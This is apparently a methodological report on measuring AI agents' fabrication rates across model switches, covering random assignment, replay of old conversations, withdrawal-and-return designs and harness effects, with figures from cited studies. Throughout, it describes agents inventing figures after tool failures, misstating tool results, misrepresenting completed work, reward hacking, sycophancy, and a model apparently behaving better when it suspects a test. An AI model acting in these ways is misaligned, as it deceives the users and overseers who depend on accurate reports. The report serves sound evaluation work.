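A second switch date can be more informative than thousands of extra sessions around the first. For example, a company that was using Fable 5 when Anthropic suspended it had a second change of model to examine. A coincidence that explained the difference in fabrication rates at the first change would have had to happen again in reverse at the second.

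## Study designs that isolate the model within one deployment

A company that plans its change of model can separate the effect of the new model from that of other changes made on the same day. It can assign each new task to one of the two versions at random, run both versions on the same old requests, or go back to version A for a while and see whether the fabrication rate returns to its earlier level.

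### Random assignment

When an analyst starts a task, the harness picks version A or version B at random, and that version handles the whole task, including any follow-up questions. Reviewers then compare the two sets of tasks.

Random assignment makes each version equally likely to receive awkward reconciliations, requests from hurried analysts and tasks that run during database problems. The same applies to differences that nobody recorded, which standardisation can't adjust for. Some imbalance will remain by chance, but the confidence interval already allows for it.

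*Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) describes a test of this kind at the company Funnel, on Reef, an internal data agent much like the one in the invented example. Funnel randomly assigned each new task to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, or Claude Opus 4.8, and the task stayed with that model. GLM took 7.8 seconds per model call and Opus took 18.1, but GLM averaged 19 tool calls per task to Opus's 11 and took 14% longer to finish. In two runs, GLM repeated one successful database query, 113 times in one run and 254 in the other. In one of those runs, it was trying to get more rows from a tool that only showed the first 20.

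The report omits most of what a reader would need to judge the comparison, including the number of tasks, the length of the test, any confidence intervals, and whether users could tell which model they had. It also has no figures on whether the answers were correct or invented. A model that can see only 20 rows and has to report a total has a clear opportunity to fabricate, but someone would have to read the sessions to find out whether it did.

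Random assignment also can't remove the effects of a faulty harness. Some of Reef's saved instructions named tables and fields that did not exist, and Opus handled most such problems better than GLM. Both models received the same bad instructions, so the comparison was fair in that respect, but some of the gap between the models might disappear once Funnel corrects the instructions.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that compared Javo, a model trained to sell, with GPT-5.2 on 100 shopping, travel and service websites. Visitors got one of the two agents at random and kept it if they came back. Auditors who did not know which agent they were reading looked for unsupported claims about products or policies, a measure close to fabrication. They found such claims in 0.15% of Javo's turns and 0.56% of GPT-5.2's.

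Differences between visitors are unlikely to explain that gap, but the prompts could have contributed to it. Tannenbaum attributes any difference between the agents to the model weights, but GPT-5.2 also received an extra block of general sales instructions. Tannenbaum runs the company behind Javo, and the study had no independent statistical review.

His study includes two checks worth copying. In an *A/A test*, both groups get the same treatment, so a difference between them points to a fault in the assignment or the logging. The other check compares each group's size with its planned size. If the company assigned 700 tasks by coin toss and found records of 400 for version A and 300 for version B, chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in 5,000 attempts. More likely, some of version B's sessions are missing, perhaps because they crashed before the harness saved them.

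Missing outcomes can bias a randomized comparison even when the logs are complete. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, randomly assigned a model to each new conversation with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and asked users to rate its work. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, and those who did tended to send more messages. If one model leads people to give up early, it may also change who leaves a rating. For the same reason, the company's reviewers should read a random sample of all the assigned tasks rather than the ones analysts complained about.

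### Hiding the version and separating its memory

If analysts can see which version they have, they may save their hard questions for the one they trust. The harness can hide the name, although some analysts will recognise a version by its style. An analyst may also abandon a task and restart it, hoping to get the other version. The company should count that task under the version it first assigned, and do the same when a safety filter passes a request to another model.

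Each version needs its own copy of the agent's memory and working files from the first day, because shared notes can make an invented figure look sourced. Suppose version A invents the figure 412 and saves it in notes that both versions read. Version B later reads the note and reports 412 to an analyst. Reviewers then find a basis for the figure in version B's record and count no fabrication, even though the number is invented.

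Stored material can easily contaminate a comparison, as Son, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*. They were testing whether an agent answered better when it could look up its earlier reasoning. They reused the same questions across runs, so the agent could retrieve its own previous conclusions. In one run, all 100 questions already had a stored entry. Fixing this lowered the score on one dataset from 0.295 to 0.228. They recommend searching the memory for the test questions before starting.

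When ten sessions all edit the same project files, separate copies are impractical, but the company can assign whole projects to a version. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a similar design, in which researchers randomised customers instead of individual chats. The same pool of human operators handled difficult cases from both groups, and the researchers checked that the groups had been similar before the experiment. Assigning whole projects widens the confidence interval because sessions within a project resemble each other.

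Even with random assignment, the judge may be better at spotting one version's fabrications than the other's. Analysts who use both versions during the test will also write requests suited to a mixture of the two, so the test can miss the habits they would form after a complete switch.

### Replaying old conversations

Replay gives the new version work that the old one has already handled. OpenAI's deployment simulation, published in June 2026, is the largest example in this report. Williams and colleagues describe the procedure:

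1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep the conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use automated graders to label the reply for 20 types of misbehaviour. The share of replies with each label is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

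The study used about 1.3 million conversations, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers fixed the final GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of some type of disallowed content, such as hate or extremism, changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts got it right in 7. None of the 13 cases involved fabrication, and the simulation's record there is more mixed. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies.

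| | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

"Lying about tools" covers misstated and invented tool results, so it is the closest category to what the company counts. Its forecast was almost exact, and OpenAI would have known from it to expect the rate to triple. But the simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, and they rose by a fifth. The worst error was for calculator hacking, where the observed rate was 21 times the forecast. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts for the three releases.

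Williams and colleagues traced the errors by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. A perfect replay would reproduce the model's live rates, so any gap had to come from the replay environment. They then compared this replay with one that started from GPT-5.2's conversations to see how much the choice of prefixes mattered. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without the environment's contribution, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main fault was that the replay software differed from the production software, and they have since fixed the difference.

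The company shouldn't compare version B's replays with version A's live record. If agents in general fabricate less in the replay environment, version B will look better for that reason alone. Replaying both versions exposes them to the same faults in the environment, although a fault could still affect one version more than the other.

Models also seldom recognise replayed conversations as tests, whereas they recognise most artificial tests. GPT-5.2 classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of the standard evaluations. This matters if a version behaves better when it suspects a test, as Fable 5.2 appeared to in peralice's experiment.

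### Replaying an agent that uses tools

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and the systems and data those tools access have usually changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

For coding agents, OpenAI had a language model simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI's own staff. The simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. The researchers then asked another model to pick the real continuation from pairs of one real and one simulated. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these resources and in 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

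In a study of fabrication, simulated failures matter as much as simulated successes, because a model has no missing figures to invent if the simulator always returns a complete table. Williams and colleagues note that the original session helps reproduce lost connections and similar faults, which often lead to misbehaviour.

A method that takes fewer resources is to feed the new version the recorded tool outputs, which *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls mock replay. It works as long as the new version makes the same tool calls. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) points out that a recording played back in a fixed order returns the wrong result as soon as the agent makes two look-ups in a different order. Matching each call to its recorded result solves that, but the recording has no result for a query the old version never made.

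The company's agent mostly reads figures, so a better option is to restore a read-only copy of the database from the date of each request and let both model versions query it. The company would have to recreate the original timeouts and errors on the same tables for both versions.

### What a replayed turn leaves out

A replay that stops after the first reply can count a session as clean even if the model would have fabricated something later. Suppose an analyst asks about late orders, and version B correctly reports the total for two of three warehouses. In real use, the analyst would ask for the third, that query would time out, and version B might invent the missing number.

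The opposite error can also happen if the replay starts in the middle of a session, because version A did all the earlier work. Version B may repeat a figure that version A invented two turns earlier, which it would not have done if it had handled the session from the start.

The person in the conversation doesn't adapt during a replay either. They wrote their requests while using version A, and the replay can't show how they would have written to version B. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in early experiments, but later consequences may matter more for agents that carry files and results from one step to the next. Replaying from the opening request to the final report would capture the agent's own later steps, but not the analyst's reactions.

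Old logs also omit some work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists tasks that people diverted by hand and requests that users never sent because the old system was slow. If the analysts had stopped trusting version A with reconciliations, replaying its recent work would hardly test version B on reconciliations.

### Toloka's test on 711 fixed tasks

A company can also write a set of tasks and run both versions on it. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports such a test of GPT-5.5 and two variants of its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents made five attempts at each of 711 office tasks in six fields, including airlines, logistics and travel. A run passed only if the agent left the database exactly as an expert had specified.

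At medium effort, Sol's pass rate was 3.7 points lower than GPT-5.5's (95% interval 1.8 to 5.7), and Terra's was 8.7 points lower (6.7 to 10.7). At a higher effort setting, Sol's was 4.0 points lower and Terra's was 6.7 points lower. Yet Sol had beaten GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public tests of agents. Toloka found that GPT-5.6 often took the correct action and then kept acting, for instance by opening a second ticket.

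Every comparison was within the same task, so differences in the tasks can't explain these results, but timing could. Toloka ran GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, and it acknowledges that it can't rule out a hidden change in how OpenAI served the models. Son and colleagues had a similar problem, because the version of their agent with memory ran first in all eight pairs and their servers became about 3.5 times slower over the campaign. Alternating the two versions on the same days avoids this problem if the old version is still available.

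The tasks were also the same for both versions only at the start. A language model played the user and responded to whatever the agent wrote, so the conversations could diverge. Toloka reviewed the tasks that went from nearly always passing to nearly always failing, and in about a fifth of them the simulated user had behaved differently with the two versions. Simulating the user lets a test include later turns, but the reactions come from a model rather than a real person.

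Toloka sells evaluation services, so it has a commercial interest in advising companies to test their own workflows before upgrading. It also measured outcomes by the state of a database, which doesn't show whether the agent reported its work truthfully. An agent that opens an extra ticket and accurately reports doing so fails the task without fabricating anything.

### Withdrawing a version and bringing it back

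In an A-B-A design, the company runs version A, switches to version B, and then returns to version A. If version B lowered the fabrication rate, the rate should rise again after the switch back to version A. Suppose the company in the invented example ran a third set of 400 sessions and got one of two results.

| | Version A | Version B | Version A again |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 24 | 12 | 23 |
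| Second result | 24 | 12 | 13 |

The first result is hard to explain as a coincidence. The second suggests that something else improved in the meantime and stayed improved.

To estimate the effect, the company subtracts the average rate for the two version A periods from version B's rate. If the periods are equally long, this cancels a steady trend. For example, if practice alone lowered the rate from 7% to 6% to 5%, version A would average 6%, the same as version B, so the estimated effect would be zero.

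The main weakness is *carry-over*, where something from one period still affects the next. Analysts may keep habits they learned with version B, or the agent may keep reading notes that version B wrote. Version A then does better when it returns, so the second result in the table could occur even if version B did help. The company can restore the old memory and prompts and ignore the first few days after each switch, but it can't make the analysts forget what they learned.

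Switching between model versions more often helps isolate the model's effect. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) proposes randomly assigning configurations to isolated periods, with each configuration appearing early and late about equally often. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) gives an estimator that accounts for carry-over if the duration of the carry-over is known.

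The number of periods limits what the company can conclude. Suppose it splits eight weeks into four pairs and tosses a coin to decide which version goes first in each pair. There are 16 possible orders, so even if version B does better in every pair, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 in 16, or 0.125. Six pairs would lower that minimum to about 0.03 but would take twelve weeks.

Going back to version A can also expose the analysts to more fabrications. If version A fabricates in 6% of sessions and version B in 3%, then over another 400 sessions with version A, about 12 more of them will contain fabrications than if the analysts had used version B.

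### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, a US government order accidentally created a withdrawal of this kind. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later an export control directive cut off all customers' access until 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the interruption to study whether the stronger model helped developers finish more work.

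Hua studied public pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project can accept, or "merge". Claude Code can add a line naming the model, so Hua could tell which model a developer had used. Hua followed 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never used Fable 5.

| Phase | Dates | Fable 5 users' pull requests that named Fable 5 |
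|---|---|---|
| Before release | 26 May to 9 June | None |
| First access | 9 to 12 June | 82.3% |
| Suspension | 15 to 30 June | 0.9% |
| Restored access | 2 to 15 July | 26.9% |

The outcome was whether a pull request was merged within seven days. Hua fitted this regression:

merged = developer's usual level + level for that day + b₀ × before release + b₁ × first access + b₃ × restored access + error

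The developer's usual level removes lasting differences between developers, such as how easy their projects are. The level for each day removes anything that affected both groups on that date. The three b terms apply only to the Fable 5 users. After these adjustments, each b term measures how far their merge rate in one phase differed from their rate during the suspension. The effect of access is the average of b₁ and b₃.

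That average was +1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3), so access to Fable 5 may have made no difference to the merge rate or may have raised it by a few points. The term b₀ works as a check because nobody had Fable 5 before its release or during the suspension. It was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is not clearly different from zero, but the interval is too wide to rule out a difference larger than the estimated effect.

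The design depends on the assumption that the two groups would have changed in similar ways without the suspension. The outside order makes this more plausible because developers did not choose when to lose Fable 5, so their projects and moods can't explain the timing. Hua also left out the weekend after the suspension began and the day access returned, because pull requests opened then might contain code written with the previous model. The company would take the same precaution against carry-over.

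The model's return gives a less clear comparison than its withdrawal. Only about a quarter of these developers' pull requests named Fable 5 again. Dividing the effect of access by the share of work that used the model gives +2.7 points per pull request (−2.6 to +8.0). The two periods of access also involved somewhat different products, because the restored version had more safeguards than the first and subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July.

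Merge rates also had little room to improve, because the Fable 5 users were already getting 92.7% of their pull requests merged before the model's release. In a sample of 2,019 of their pull requests, these users had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A developer who merges a change within half an hour, as was typical here, may never discover that the agent invented a test result. Hua also checked merges within one hour, which had more room to rise, and found a change of 0.0 points (−5.8 to +5.8).

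The study does not directly measure fabrication, because a merge shows that a developer accepted the code, not that the agent described its work truthfully. Even a large change in fabrication could have an undetectable effect on the merge rate. Suppose Fable 5 halved the share of pull requests involving a fabrication, from 6% to 3%, and each fabrication made a merge 20 percentage points less likely. The merge rate would rise by only 0.6 percentage points, well inside Hua's interval. A company that kept its session records from June and July 2026 could use the same dates to count fabrications directly.

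### How the designs compare

The table shows which causes of a false difference each design removes, assuming that the company carries it out properly.

| Other cause | Before and after | Random assignment | Replay of both versions | Withdrawal and return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks | Leaves | Removes on average | Removes | Reduces |
| Analysts' practice | Leaves | Removes on average | Removes | Reduces if steady |
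| Outside events and drift | Leaves | Removes on average | Removes if runs alternate | Reduces |
| Shared memory and files | Leaves | Removes if kept separate | Removes if each run starts clean | Removes if reset |
| Judge less accurate for one version | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |

Replay does best in this table because it controls the most variables, but unlike the other designs, it doesn't include analysts responding to answers in real use.

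### A protocol for one deployment and a few hundred sessions

For a small team, I would make replay the main comparison and use random assignment to check it on live work, because replay can be more likely to detect a difference when the sample is small. Suppose the company expects 400 new tasks over the next two months and assigns 200 to each version. If the true fabrication rates were 6% and 3%, the difference would be statistically significant only about 30% of the time. Replaying 400 old requests under both versions would detect it a little over 60% of the time, if the results overlap as they did in the earlier paired example.

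1. *Write the plan.* Before anyone runs anything, record the definition of a fabrication, the denominator, the main comparison and the size of difference that would change the decision.
2. *Check that only the model differs.* Send one request through the harness under each version and compare the complete text that reaches the provider. Son and colleagues suggest this check after a difference in how their software read answers produced an apparent gain of 37 points, which fell to one point when both sides used the same code.
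3. *Draw the requests.* Take 400 opening requests at random from recent months, including sessions that analysts abandoned. If sessions with tool failures are too rare, add more of them and weight the results back to the normal mix.
4. *Prepare the environment.* Restore the data as it stood on each date, recreate the original tool failures, start every run with the same memory, and block any action that could affect a live system.
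5. *Run both versions.* Alternate them on the same days and choose at random which goes first on each request. Let each run continue to its final report.
6. *Score the records blind.* Remove the version names and shuffle the sessions. Have people read a sample of unflagged sessions from each version to estimate what the judge missed.
7. *Compare the pairs.* Report the number of requests on which only version A fabricated, the number on which only version B did, and the interval for the difference.
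8. *Check on live work.* Assign the next few hundred tasks at random, by project if sessions share files, and keep each task with its version. Have reviewers read these sessions in the same way.

The live check will be too small to confirm that the fabrication rate has halved. With 200 tasks per version and observed rates of 6% and 3%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 7 percentage points. The live check can still reveal a serious failure that replay missed, such as fabrications that appear only after an analyst asks a second question.

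If the harness can't run two versions at once, the company can replace the last step with several planned switches between them. The company should run the replay before it gives up version A, because once the provider withdraws that version, neither a fair replay nor a switch back is possible.

If the replay shows one version fabricating more and the live results show the opposite, averaging them would hide the conflict. The reviewers should read the live sessions with fabrications and find the turn where each fabrication began. If most began after the first reply, the replay left out the part of the work where most fabrications start. If they began in the first reply, the company should replay those requests and look for a difference between the test environment and the real one.

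## What one deployment shows about others

Suppose the company's replay and live check both indicate that version B lowered its fabrication rate by about three percentage points. That settles whether the switch helped in the company's own agent. A second company planning the same switch wants to know whether its own rate would fall, but its harness, analysts and work are different.

### Why more sessions don't help

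A simple way to separate these questions is to split the effect of the switch into two parts:

effect in deployment d = average effect + part specific to deployment d

The average effect is the mean change across a group of deployments, such as all companies whose agents query databases. The specific part is the difference between that mean and the effect in one deployment.

The company's 3-point fall combines the average effect across deployments, an effect specific to this company, and sampling error. Reading more sessions shrinks the sampling error but can't separate the other two. The average effect might be a 3-point fall, with nothing unusual about this company, or it might be zero, with something about this company producing the whole fall. The records would look the same in both cases, even with a million sessions. One deployment also can't show how much the specific effect varies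 between deployments, just as one person's height can't show how much heights vary.

The company therefore has to assume a figure. Suppose the specific parts have a standard deviation of 2 points. A prediction for the second company then has three sources of uncertainty: the first company's specific part, the second company's, and the sampling error of 1.46 points calculated earlier. Together they give

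√(2² + 2² + 1.46²) ≈ 3.2 points

The 95% range extends 1.96 times this far on either side of a 3-point fall, from a 9-point fall to a 3-point rise. The table shows how the range depends on the assumed variation.

| Standard deviation between deployments | 400 sessions per version | Unlimited sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | −5.9 to −0.1 | −3.0 |
| 1 point | −7.0 to +1.0 | −5.8 to −0.2 |
| 2 points | −9.2 to +3.2 | −8.5 to +2.5 |

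If deployments don't differ, the company only needs more sessions. But if they vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, even unlimited sessions barely narrow the range. The company can't tell from its records which row applies.

The calculation assumes that the specific parts follow a bell curve, that both companies are independent random draws from the same group, and that nobody knows anything else about the average effect. It also assumes that the first company counted correctly and removed confounders. Percentage points can also be a poor scale, because a 9-point fall is possible only where version A fabricates in at least 9% of sessions. At a company where version A's rate is 1%, the rate might halve but can't fall by 3 points.

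### Whether the gap changes with the harness

How much of a result is specific to one deployment is partly an empirical question, and several studies have run the same models in more than one harness. Most of them measure completed tasks. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, a research agenda from October 2026, says it is still unclear how much the model and the harness each contribute to dishonest reports.

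A harness can change every model's results without changing the difference between models. If a better harness lowered both versions' fabrication rates by two percentage points, the effect of switching versions would stay the same. The important factor here is the interaction, meaning a change in the difference between versions.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a leaderboard on which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in the standard harness, which is a good reason not to compare version B in one company with version A in another. But the harness comparison covers only one model, so it doesn't show whether a gap between two models would change.

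They tested this themselves by running three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks, twice each. The harnesses ranged from a minimal one to one that checked each step and could recover from errors.

| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each of the three models came first in one of the three harnesses. When each pair of models was compared across each pair of harnesses, their order reversed in six of nine cases, the most possible with three harnesses. But Kimi's lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved harness is only one run in 200, and three equally good models would average 4.5 reversals by chance. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that harnesses matter than that they change the models' order.

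A study of false confessions comes closer to fabrication. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, gave agents correct work and then falsely blamed that work for a later fault. The agents had evidence supporting the work but could not get the facts needed to confirm whether it had caused the fault, so the right response was to keep the work and ask for more information. The table shows how often two of the models accepted at least part of the blame.

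| Harness | MiniMax-M3 | Grok-4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33.5% | 29.0% | −4.5 points |
| Codex | 32.5% | 36.4% | +3.9 points |
| Hermes | 31.4% | 40.6% | +9.2 points |
| OpenCode | 30.7% | 43.4% | +12.7 points |

A company that used Claude Code and switched from MiniMax to Grok would have seen a slightly lower rate of false confessions. In the other three harnesses, the same switch would have made them more common. Each rate comes from at most 365 runs, so the gap in Claude Code could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a change of 17 points between Claude Code and OpenCode. A language model judged the confessions, and it agreed with experts in 85% of the runs they checked.

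Differences in task scores can be just as sensitive to the deployment. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 98 research tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. In the Claude Code harness, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 46.97 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 22.12. In the Codex harness, GLM scored 32.85 and Gemini 37.59. Switching from Gemini to GLM would therefore raise the score by about 25 points in Claude Code but lower it by about 5 in Codex. The subject also mattered, since a third model, Seed2.1 Pro, did better with Codex in biology and chemistry but with Claude Code in physics.

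These models come from different developers, and successive versions of one model may behave more alike. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four models in five harnesses on 156 simulated bank customer cases and checked whether the agent followed the bank's rules. The four include two DeepSeek models that look like an ordinary upgrade, and the table shows how often each handled a case correctly.

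| Harness | V4 Flash | V4.1 Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | 88.5% | 88.5% | 0.0 points |
| Tool loop | 84.6% | 88.5% | +3.9 points |
| Tool loop, rules available only by search | 89.7% | 87.8% | −1.9 points |
| Tool loop with a long customer history | 85.9% | 87.8% | +1.9 points |
| Tool loop with a reviewer | 92.9% | 89.7% | −3.2 points |

The newer DeepSeek version looks better than the older one, worse or the same, depending on the harness, but chance could account for every difference between them. A Qwen model varied more, ranking first of the four models with a reviewer and last when it had to search for the rules. A test for an interaction across all four models gave a p-value of 0.07, and Huyut rightly calls the evidence suggestive.

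### Dividing the variation into parts

Reversals are striking, but they don't show how large the interaction is compared with the usual difference between models. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, measured this by running every combination of five models and five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. They divided each average score as follows:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + variation between reruns

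The model effect is the difference between a model's average across all harnesses and the overall average. The harness effect is the difference between a harness's average across all models and the overall average. The interaction is what remains of the average for a particular model and harness after subtracting the overall average and both effects. Each part's share of the variance is the sum of its squares across all runs divided by the total sum of squares.

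The earlier invented test of two harnesses is a small example. Version A fabricated in 6% of sessions in the existing harness and 7% in the revised one, and version B in 3% and 1%. The overall average is 4.25%. Version A's average is 2.25 points above it and version B's is 2.25 below. Each harness's average is only 0.25 points from the overall average, and the interaction is 0.75 points in each cell. Ignoring sampling error, the model accounts for 89% of the variance, the harness for 1% and the interaction for 10%.

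The effect of switching versions is 3 points in one harness and 6 in the other, even though the interaction accounts for only 10% of the variance. This can happen because the harness effect cancels when the company subtracts one version's rate from the other's, but the interaction does not.

In the medical study, the model accounted for 58% of the variance on average across four groups of tasks, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12%, and reruns for 18%. These shares varied by type of task. The harness and the interaction together accounted for 40% when agents had to find facts in long patient histories. Reruns accounted for 40% on data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded.

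Some of the interaction's 12% is also due to chance, because each pair's average comes from only three runs. The design has 16 degrees of freedom for the interaction and 50 for reruns, so rerun variation alone should contribute about 18 × 16 ÷ 50 ≈ 6 of the 12 points. The results suggest that a large difference between models will often keep its direction in a new harness, while a small one may not. All five models were open-weight, and the scores measured task success, so the percentages can't be applied directly to fabrication.

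The study also found that harnesses often differed more in how often the agent answered than in how good its answers were. On calculations and patient histories, the share of runs with an answer differed by up to 54 points between harnesses. Scores on the questions that every harness answered usually differed by 2 to 6 points. A harness that often runs out of time before the final report could have a low fabrication rate per session for that reason alone.

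### Evidence that the harness matters less

Other studies give more support for results carrying over between deployments. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), pass rates differed by up to 16.8 points among twelve models in one harness, and by 4.9 to 7.2 points when the harness changed but the model stayed the same. *Harness-Bench* (2026) reports that models with higher average scores varied less across seven harnesses, so results for strong models might transfer more easily. Even so, the share of tasks that its highest-scoring model fully completed varied by about nine points.

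In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested whether the harness affects cheating. Their agents built prediction models from data containing an optional shortcut that raised the visible score but failed on hidden data. They ran two language models, each in its developer's own harness and in OpenCode, which works with both.

| | Own harness | OpenCode | Average change (95% interval) |
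|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.9% | 58.0% | +4.7 points (−3.8 to +13.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 67.0% | −4.2 points (−11.4 to +3.3) |

(The changes give equal weight to each combination of task, data size and prompt, so they differ slightly from a subtraction of the two rates.)

Neither change is statistically significant, and Prasad and colleagues conclude that the harness doesn't explain the differences between models. But the intervals are wide enough to include changes much larger than the 3 points in the company's example. The gap between the two models also shrank from about 20 points to 9. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the reduction in the gap runs from roughly −2 to 20 points, so the harness might have had no effect on the gap or might have accounted for most of it.

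Interactions are hard to detect. Finding a 3-point change in the gap from one harness to another takes about four times as many sessions in total as finding a 3-point gap in one harness, because the estimate combines four rates instead of two and each rate needs twice as many sessions. Non-significant results from studies of this size are therefore weak evidence that the gap stays the same.

A much larger study shows how an average can hide opposite effects on different models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 answers from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The type of harness explained only 0.5% of the variance, and two of the three harnesses changed the average score by less than two points. The third split each question into parts and passed them to separate calls of the same model.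 On the sycophancy test, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

### Claims that one deployment can support

One verified record is enough to show that a version can fabricate in a particular way. If version B once made up a figure of 412 orders after its query timed out, another company using version B has reason to check for the same behavior. The record doesn't show how often this happens, and a different harness might prevent it.

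A deployment can also disprove a sweeping claim. Version B fabricated in 12 sessions, which disproves any claim that it never fabricates. Likewise, one well-run test in which version B clearly fabricates more would disprove the claim that it fabricates less in every deployment.

With a suitable design, the company can conclude that switching to version B lowered the fabrication rate in its own deployment. The same records aren't enough to show that version B is more honest in general, because that claim is about an average over many deployments and the company has observed only one. The general claim also needs to specify which deployments it covers, since an average over coding agents could differ from an average over agents that query databases.

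A published result still has some value to the second company. Under the assumptions above, with a standard deviation of 2 points, there is about an 83% chance that the company's fabrication rate would fall too. That could justify testing version B first, but it is a poor substitute for the test, and nobody has measured the standard deviation that the 83% depends on.

### What a second harness or deployment adds

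The easiest way to extend the comparison is to replay the same requests under both versions in a second harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend at least two models and two harnesses, with the same tasks, budgets and scoring. If the gap between versions changes, the harness is responsible, because nothing else differs. In the invented test, the fall in the fabrication rate was 3 points in the first harness and 6 in the second, but with 400 separate sessions in each cell, the interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 7 points. The company would need more sessions or paired requests to be confident that the gap changed.

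The second harness should differ in ways that could affect fabrication, such as how it handles failed tools or long sessions. The company should also compare the kinds of fabrication, because *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found that changing the harness often altered the type of failure as well as the number.

Testing with a second harness covers only one source of variation. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 combinations of model and harness and found that the ranking of models and the best harness for each model depended on the tasks. The study ran each task once and did not fully match settings, so chance or the settings may explain some of those differences.

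A second deployment changes the harness, tasks, operators and period together. If version B lowers the fabrication rate there too, the result has held under a wider range of conditions. If it doesn't, the two companies won't know which difference was responsible. Two deployments are also too few to estimate well how much the effect varies between deployments. Suppose both companies measured their effects perfectly and found falls of 3 points and 1 point. The estimated standard deviation between deployments would be 1.4 points, but its 95% interval would run from about 0.6 to 45 points.

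Ten deployments would give a useful estimate of the spread, but predictions for an eleventh would still be uncertain. If ten companies of this size found an average fall of 3 points and the true standard deviation were 2, the range for the next company would still run from a 7-point fall to a 1-point rise. The ten would also have to be reasonably typical. If companies publish only when a new model makes a striking difference, their average will exaggerate the effect.

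### What a known mechanism adds

Knowing why version B fabricates less can be more useful than testing another deployment, because it indicates where to expect the same result. Suppose the company finds that every fabrication follows a tool failure, and that version A invents an answer after 20% of failures and version B after 10%. Tools fail in 30% of the company's sessions, which gives the original fabrication rates of 6% for version A and 3% for version B. A second company can look up its own tool failure rate. If tools fail in 5% of its sessions, it should expect its fabrication rate to fall from 1% to 0.5% with version B.

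This prediction assumes that both versions respond to failures in the second company's harness as they did in the first company's. The second company can test that with a few hundred deliberately broken queries, which takes far less work than reading thousands of ordinary sessions.

Wang and colleagues show that a mechanism's effect can depend on the deployment. Their harness let them switch off individual features, including the one that summarises old parts of a long session. Without summaries, one model's success rate on browser tasks fell by 39 points, because the history outgrew the space available in 67 of 72 runs. On medical calculations, which needed much less space, the same change made almost no difference. If version B's advantage came from writing better summaries, a company with short sessions would gain little from it.

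A mechanism can also explain why a failure persists across harnesses. In the banking study, agents often approved loan cancellations after the 14-day deadline because they miscounted the days. They handled 67% to 71% of cancellation cases correctly in each of the five harnesses. The reviewer didn't help, probably because it was the same model and made the same mistake. None of the harnesses calculated the dates for the model, so a company whose harness does could reasonably expect a different result.

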